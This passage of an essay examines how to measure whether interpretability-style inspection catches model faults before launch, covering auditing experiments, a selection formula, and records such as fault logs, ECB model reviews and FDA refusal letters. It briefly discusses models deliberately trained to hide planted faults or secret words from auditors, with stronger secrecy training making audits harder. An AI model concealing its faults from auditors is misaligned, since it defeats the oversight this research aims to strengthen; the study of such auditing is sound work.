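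The same kinds of tools had helped with planted behaviors, and Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference. A planted behavior often shows up as a concept that is out of place. If a model is hiding a secret word, for instance, an auditor can look for a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the conversation. With a natural error, the cause is usually already in the conversation. The tool may show that the model represents both "max" and the range of the function, but the auditor needs to know that one caused the other. When a change did affect the behavior, the autoencoder's descriptions stated that connection in only 0.6% of cases.

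This null result is more convincing because several of the researchers had helped to develop the tools that failed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, cites it when noting that current tools don't clearly help AI investigators. But the experiment tested whether a tool can explain a behavior that someone has already noticed, so it doesn't directly measure how often inspection reveals an unnoticed fault. The researchers also chose behaviors whose causes they could confirm by changing the prompt. Explanation methods may be more useful where no such check exists, though their failure on this easier test makes that less likely.

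Karvonen and colleagues also reconsidered the Russian replies and three other cases from the autoencoder paper. They described each behavior to two older Claude models, without giving the cause, and asked for five possible explanations. Both models had finished training before the paper appeared, so they couldn't have memorized its answers. For the Russian replies, the correct cause was among the first three guesses in 10 of 10 attempts by one model and 6 of 10 by the other. The autoencoder may have led the researchers to the right idea, but they could probably have got the same idea by asking a chatbot.

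Planted faults can be harder to find than ordinary ones in some respects. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to disclose their faults, whereas a lending model that relies too much on postcode has had no such training. Stronger secrecy training made auditing harder, so success rates on those models may understate how well the same tools would find an ordinary fault.

Investigators in these experiments also have a reason to keep looking. In the audits described in *Distill to Detect* (2026), the agents knew to look for a hidden preference, though not what it was for. Someone reviewing a model before launch has no such hint. Some practitioners whom Balayn and colleagues interviewed would have skipped the heatmaps if the model's accuracy was high enough.

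The time available also differs. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent had to stop investigating after writing 25,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book. A developer worried about an important model could spend weeks investigating it, but one with a launch date might allow only an afternoon. We can't infer what either investigation would find from an experiment with a fixed limit.

### From a measured catch rate to the selection formula

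In the selection formula, a is inspection's catch rate and b is the share of faults that other checks catch first. We can't use the success rate of an agent with an explanation method as a, because the same agent would have found some of the faults just by chatting. Those faults count toward b, so a should include only the additional faults found with the explanation method.

For the group of models in AuditBench on which inspection did best, this gives b = 0.402 and a = 0.469 − 0.402 = 0.067. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that 1% of pre-launch catches and 20% of escaped faults become public. Inspection's share of the public cases is then

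S = (0.067 × 0.01) / (0.469 × 0.01 + 0.531 × 0.2) ≈ 0.6%.

With these figures, there is a 70% chance that none of 60 public cases would involve a fault caught by inspection. The critic's observation is therefore what we would expect if inspection worked about as well as it did in this experiment. But it would then add little to the critic's case, since the experiment already measured the low catch rate directly.

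The value of a also depends on what the developer does first. If one agent with an explanation method succeeds in a share s of cases, and another with a better output test succeeds in a share t, the share that only inspection would catch is at least s − t (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of s and 1 − t. With the figures from *Introspection Adapters* (s = 44% and t = 53%), that share could be anywhere from 0% to 44%. To narrow this range, researchers would have to record which faults each method finds, or give both tools to the same agent, whereas AuditBench tested its tools one at a time.

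Two further adjustments would be necessary for real launches. The formula counts all faults present before launch, including those in models that nobody inspects, so if developers inspect half their models and the faults are evenly spread, a falls by half. And if w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of different kinds of fault among those that developers actually create, the overall rate is

a = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …,

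where each aᵢ is the rate for one kind. Experiments with planted faults can measure the aᵢ, but the researchers choose the mix of faults themselves, so the experiments can't supply the weights. In Szablewski and colleagues' models, for example, a mixture with equal numbers of directly trained and distilled habits would give the activation oracles an average accuracy of about 29%, while one with nine distilled habits for every directly trained one would give about 19%.

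## What records would reveal the missing cases?

Experiments with planted faults show how well a method works in a test, but only records of real launches can show how many faults inspection has caught. Developers and regulators hold most of these records. A useful record would help estimate at least one of the four unknowns in the selection formula: the share of faults that inspection catches (a), the share that other checks catch first (b), the chance that a fault caught before launch becomes public (q), and the chance that an escaped fault becomes public (p).

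| Record or study | What it could estimate | Who holds the data | Main bias that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' fault logs | All four, for one developer | Developers | Faults that nobody found or wrote down |
| Confidential pooled reports | Which kinds of fault inspection catches | A neutral body | People choose what to report |
| Supervisors' totals | p, and sometimes b | Regulators | Supervisors choose which models to examine |
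| Compulsory publication | a and b | Regulators, then everyone | Developers may write less down |
| Two independent reviews of the same models | The total number of faults, and so a | Whoever commissions the reviews | Faults that both teams miss |
| Blind tests on old systems | a, for faults that escaped | Researchers with access to the old models | Faults that inspection had already caught are absent |
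| Before-and-after comparisons | a, relative to what other checks leave | Organizations that adopt inspection | Other changes made at the same time |

### Fault logs

A single fault log can supply every value the formula needs. Suppose a bank has logged 200 faults in its models over several years, with the method that gave the first sign of each. Before launch, inspection found 30 and other checks found 110. The other 60 were found after launch, so a is 15% and b is 55%. If 2 of the 140 faults found before launch and 12 of the 60 found afterwards became public, then q is 1.4%, p is 20%, and p/q is 14.

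As before, unnoticed faults distort the estimates. If the bank's models contain 100 of them, a is really 10%, p is 7.5% and p/q is about 5.

Such logs are still probably the best source. Srivastava and Sah need similar data on failures caught before they take effect, and they consider partnerships with the organizations that run AI systems the most direct way to get it. But proposals for AI incident reporting usually don't cover such logs. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports to outside bodies, and explicitly set aside companies' internal bug tracking and help desk tickets.

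A log also has to record what happened after the discovery. Practitioners surveyed by Chappidi and Singh described five systems that they thought their organizations should have dropped but didn't. One practitioner had warned that a tool for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client wanted an AI product anyway. If a log recorded only the warning, it would look as if the organization had dropped the tool in response.

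Companies that volunteer their logs will probably be the ones with good logs and good results. A regulator or auditor could reduce this bias by choosing companies at random and asking for the whole log instead of selected entries.

### Confidential reporting, as in aviation

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others in US aviation can report their own mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports. It can't fine anyone, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A similar system for AI could let engineers report problems they caught before launch, which they would never publish under their company's name.

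A reporting system would have to explicitly accept faults fixed before launch. Wei and Heim classify these as hazards, not near misses, so a system that copied aviation's categories might exclude them. They also found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, since the two goals call for opposite designs. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight separate voluntary programs for different groups of workers. In AI, developers, outside auditors and corporate customers may each know about different faults.

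Pooled reports could show which kinds of fault inspection tends to catch, and they would give a minimum number of catches. They couldn't give a catch rate. If engineers reported 300 inspection catches and 900 catches by other checks, the true ratio might be one to three, or inspection's share might be smaller because engineers are more likely to report a strange heatmap than a failed test. If the reports are also stripped of names, researchers can't check which faults became public, so the body that receives the reports would have to check this before deleting the names.

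Voluntary reporting can capture most incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the regulator's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had also reported. But a bird strike often leaves a dent or a carcass, and several people may know about it. A fault that one team fixed in an afternoon leaves much less evidence. Health care may be a better guide. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting there missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

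### Totals from bank supervisors

Supervisors can require access to records that companies would not volunteer, and can publish totals without identifying anyone. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has done this for the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) summarizes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The investigations produced more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them in the top two of four severity grades.

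The problems the ECB found in banks' models were serious enough that 74% of the 253 decisions that followed restricted or modified the use of a model. A bank's capital requirements depend on its risk-weighted assets, and the ECB estimated that the restrictions and model changes would add about €275 billion, or 12%, to those covered by the models it investigated.

However, the review covers the wrong stage for the survivorship question, because nearly all the models were already approved and in use. Its findings are therefore mostly escaped faults. They could help estimate p if someone counted how many had become public before the ECB published its totals. Only the ECB could do this, because its report doesn't link findings to named banks.

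Three other features of the review limit what one can infer from it:

- A finding is a breach of the rules and may not be a fault in the sense used here. Some resulted from unclear guidance or from differences in how national authorities had read the requirements.
- The ECB chose credit-risk models partly because they were large or seemed to perform badly, so the average model probably has fewer problems. It did examine nearly all the models for market risk and for the risk that a trading partner defaults.
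- The totals are not broken down by method of discovery. One common finding was that scores for small borrowers did a poor job of separating good risks from bad ones, which a supervisor can establish by comparing scores with defaults.

The ECB could publish something more useful from files it presumably already has. It also investigates models when a bank asks to introduce a new one or make a major change to an old one. Problems found this way would be real cases of an outside reviewer catching a fault before the model goes into use. If the ECB reported them separately, along with the method that gave the first sign of each, outsiders could compare inspection with other checks. There should be plenty of cases, since the ECB launched 78 investigations of internal models in 2024 alone, according to PwC Legal's *Financial Services*.

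The files may contain less about what the banks' own staff caught. Almost half of the banks that the ECB reviewed for general practices had missing or incomplete guidelines for documenting their models, and few had a comprehensive framework for managing model risk. If large, closely supervised banks have these gaps, other developers' fault logs may be patchy too.

### Drug refusals and company announcements

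The best measurement of anything like q comes from drug regulation. When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems its reviewers found before the drug went on sale. For many years, the agency generally couldn't publish these letters unless it later approved the drug, but the company could disclose as much as it liked.

*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015) compared 61 of the confidential letters with the companies' press releases. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) did the same for letters about applications the agency found too incomplete to review, and also searched the companies' filings to investors.

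| | Refusals to approve, 2008–2013 | Refusals to review, 2008–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 61 | 103 |
| Letters the company announced | 50 (82%) | 16 (16%) |
| Reasons given in the letters | 687 | 644 |
| Reasons the company disclosed | 93 (14%) | 35 (5%) |

The publicity rate depends heavily on what one counts. Companies announced most refusals to approve, but in 13 cases the press release matched nothing in the refusal letter. According to seven of the letters, patients who took the drug had higher death rates, but only one company mentioned this in its press release. An AI developer might similarly announce a model's delay without mentioning the fault or how it was found.

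Karst and Torrente (2015), two lawyers who write about the drug industry, objected to the study of approvals in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*. They complain that the study leaves out which reasons were material to investors and how many of the companies had to report to the US securities regulator. They also suspect the FDA staff among the researchers of campaigning for the power to publish the letters. The complaint about materiality matters less for a publicity rate than for judging whether companies misled investors, because a reason that a company omits as immaterial is still missing from the public record. But press releases alone understate disclosure somewhat. In 7 of the 33 cases with both a press release and a filing to investors, the filing contained more.

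If we used these rates for q and kept p at 20%, as in the earlier invented examples, p/q would be only 1.5 for refusals to approve and about 4 for refusals to review. Survivorship bias would then be fairly mild, and a critic who found no inspection catches in 60 public cases would have a strong argument.

The true p/q for AI models is probably much higher, because a drug company has more reason to disclose problems. An outside agency has refused its application, investors are waiting for the result, and the delay needs some explanation. Differences between drug companies support this. Companies whose shares trade in the US disclosed 14 of 42 refusals to review, compared with 1 of 35 for private companies. Private companies disclosed 1.8% of the reasons, which would make p/q about 11. A bank that removes postcode from an unreleased model has received no refusal and has no delay to explain,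 so its q is likely to be even lower.

The drug comparison is therefore most useful as a rough upper limit on q. Its method applies here better than its numbers do. Someone with lawful access to confidential files compares them with public statements and publishes only the totals. A bank supervisor could do this with reviews of lending models to measure q instead of guessing it.

### When publication is compulsory

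In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters. All concerned drugs it had since approved, and most had already appeared in the approval documents, according to Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. This collection has its own survivorship bias because it leaves out drugs whose problems the companies never solved. There may be many of those, since in the study of refusals to review, companies had not resubmitted 37 of 98 applications, even though half of these had been waiting for more than six years.

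An AI law could easily have the same flaw. If developers had to publish their pre-launch findings only when they launched a system, the record would omit every system they cancelled because of a fault, and those cancellations may be the most important successes of inspection.

The FDA partly filled the gap in September 2025, when it released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. Fierce Biotech reports that the agency suspended this practice in April 2026, after an unnamed drug company petitioned against it, and posted 14 more letters in July. The agency has also proposed a rule that would give publication a firmer legal basis. A researcher who counted letters by month without knowing this history would mistake the pause in publication for a drop in refusals.

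Compulsory publication also changes how companies behave. BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* describes how the company Disc published its own letter when it announced a rejection in February 2026. A publicity rate measured before such a policy therefore no longer applies once the policy is in place.

If AI developers had to publish every written finding, their staff might discuss faults in person and leave the file empty. A company could also redact its model's inputs as trade secrets, and the published finding may then not reveal what inspection found. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) describes a possible remedy from Europe, where drug companies must justify each proposed redaction and the regulator decides. The experts also recommend publication deadlines and a standard set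 of searchable details for each letter.

Even complete publication would cover only what the regulator had seen. A drug that a company abandoned before applying never receives a letter, and a fault that a developer fixed before an outside review would not appear in the reviewer's findings.

### Security bugs in web browsers

Browser release notes offer a comparison, since the cases they obscure are often bugs found by the developer's own staff. For many years, Google's notes for Chrome individually credited outside researchers for the security bugs they reported, but usually covered bugs found by Google's internal audits and automated tests in a single general line. More recent notes also credit some of Google's own finds individually. Mozilla's notes for Firefox often group many memory errors, including those its developers found, into one entry. A reader who counted named discoverers would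 have thought that outsiders found a much larger share of the bugs than they did.

Both projects generally open their security bug reports to the public some time after the fix, and each report shows who filed it. A researcher could compare those reports with the release notes and calculate how much more visible the outsiders' discoveries were.

The comparison carries over to AI models only in part. It confirms that a developer can keep finding faults and give them little publicity without wanting to hide them. But most of these bugs were in browsers already in use, and developers usually fix bugs caught in test versions without issuing a security notice. Browser makers also pay outsiders for reports, publish much of their code and give every bug its own record, whereas a fault in a lending model may have no record beyond a changed line in a training script. The numerical gap between insiders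 and outsiders in browsers would therefore be a poor estimate of p/q.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

All these records contain only faults that someone noticed. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can sometimes estimate how many others went unnoticed.

Suppose two teams examine the same models without consulting each other. Team A finds 20 faults and team B finds 15, and 10 of the faults are on both lists. Team A therefore found 10 of team B's 15, or two-thirds. If team B's faults are a fair sample of all the faults, team A found about two-thirds of the total, so its 20 faults imply a total of 30. In symbols, with n₁ and n₂ faults on the lists and m on both,

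estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the teams found 25 different faults, so about 5 remain. By the same estimate, Team A caught 67% of all the faults and Team B caught 50%, rates that can't be calculated from a list of known faults alone. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and the usual 95% interval for the total runs from 25, the number already found, to about 36.

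The estimate fails badly if both teams miss the same kind of fault. Suppose the models also contain 30 faults that neither team can see, such as badly chosen prediction targets (medical costs in the health-risk algorithm, for example). The two lists don't change, so the teams still estimate 30 faults and can't tell from the lists that the true total is 60. There are 35 faults left instead of 5, and team A's catch rate is 33% instead of 67%.

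The estimate can also be too high. Suppose there are 30 misleading cues and 30 faults of another kind. A team that uses explanation methods finds 24 cues and 3 other faults, while a team that uses output tests finds 3 cues and 24 other faults. About 5 faults would be on both lists by chance, so the estimated total would be 27 × 27 / 5, or about 146, when the true total is 60.

Both errors follow from one formula. If N is the true total, and x and y are the chances that team A and team B find a given fault, the estimate will be roughly

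N / (1 + cov(x, y) / (x̄ȳ)),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all faults. The covariance, cov(x, y), is positive when faults that are easy for one team are also easy for the other, which makes the estimate too low. It is negative when the teams specialize in different faults, which makes the estimate too high. The teams can reduce the problem by making a separate estimate for each kind of fault. They could also ask someone to plant a few faults of each kind beforehand. If neither team finds any of the planted bad targets, they will know that their estimate doesn't cover natural ones.

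Applying capture-recapture to existing incident databases, which means using the overlap between two of them to estimate how many failures both have missed, would probably give far too low an estimate. Dixon and Frase point out that the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository both rely on members of the public to submit media reports. Both will therefore miss a failure that no journalist covered.

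### Blind tests on past failures

Researchers could also mix systems whose faults are now known with apparently sound ones and ask investigators to sort them. The original version of the Epic sepsis model would be a good candidate. Investigators would receive each system and its pre-launch documents, but not the later evidence. One group would use explanation methods, while the other would have the same amount of time but could only test outputs. As in the experiments with planted faults, researchers could use the sound systems to measure how often each group raises a false alarm.

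The advantage of this design is that nobody created the faults for the experiment. Its main bias is again survivorship, because it uses faults that escaped. Suppose inspection can catch 60 of every 100 faults, and the developers inspected their models and caught 50 of those 60. Inspection can catch only 10 of the 50 faults that escaped. A blind test on the escaped faults would give a catch rate of 20%, even though the method can catch 60% of all faults.

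To avoid survivorship bias, researchers should favor systems that nobody inspected before launch. They could also add faults from developers' logs, including ones that output tests caught, because inspection might have found them later if the tests hadn't.

Investigators may recognize a famous system, and an AI agent's training data may describe it, so the researchers would need to rename the inputs or use obscure cases. Some of the "sound" systems may have undiscovered faults, and a correct warning about such a fault would count as a false alarm. The researchers would also need many systems, because if the investigators found 8 of only 20 faults, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from 19% to 64%.

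### Before and after an organization adopts inspection

If inspection works, fewer faults should escape once an organization starts using it. But other things change as well, so researchers need to compare the organization with similar ones that didn't adopt inspection.

Here is an invented example, with the number of escaped faults found per 100 systems in the first year of use:

| | Before | After | Change |
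|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations that adopted inspection | 40 | 24 | Down 40% |
| Organizations that did not | 40 | 32 | Down 20% |

Without inspection, the adopters would presumably have improved by 20% like the others, from 40 to 32. They reached 24, so inspection seems to have removed a quarter of the faults that would otherwise have escaped. If other checks catch 20% of all faults and adoption didn't change that, 80% would have escaped without inspection, and a is a quarter of that, or 20%. Economists call this design difference-in-differences. Srivastava and Sah propose using it to study human oversight of AI, because some jurisdictions require oversight earlier than others. Similar differences in when regulators require inspection would be useful here, because the organizations would not have chosen the date themselves.

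When organizations choose the date they start inspecting models, the results can mislead in both directions. A company may adopt inspection after an unusually bad year and improve the next year anyway, which would make the method look better than it is. It may also hire more reviewers or tighten its output tests at the same time. But a company that starts inspecting new models will probably inspect its running ones too, and may find old faults that would otherwise have stayed hidden, which would raise its count of escaped faults. Researchers can partly avoid this by counting only faults revealed by complaints or outcome audits, with the same audits before and after inspection starts.

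Few organizations could run this study alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect in the example, researchers would need about 1,200 systems in each group and each period, and about 1,600 escaped faults in all, assuming faults occur independently. An industry body or regulator would have to pool the data, and the participants would have to define and record faults in the same way.

### What a useful log would contain

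The log should record every fault and every inspection, including inspections that found nothing. Without those, nobody can tell whether ten faults were caught in 20 inspections or 2,000. Someone other than the person who found the fault should also classify a sample of the entries. The two investigators who coded the FDA's refusals to review agreed 91% of the time, which gives readers some reason to trust the categories.

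| Minimum field | Why researchers need it |
|---|---|
| System, version, and date of first real use or cancellation | To count all systems, including those that never launched |
| Every check performed, its date and the hours spent | To know which faulty models people inspected, and at what cost |
| Date someone found the fault, and whether it was present at launch | To separate pre-launch catches, escaped faults and faults that developed later |
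| Method that gave the first sign | To separate a from b |
| Any other method that found the fault independently | To see what only inspection would catch, and to use capture-recapture |
| Kind of fault and severity, on a fixed scale | To calculate separate catch rates and compare organizations |
| What the organization did about it | To avoid counting a fault as caught if the organization launched it anyway |
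| Date the fault became public, if it did, and through whom | To estimate q and p |
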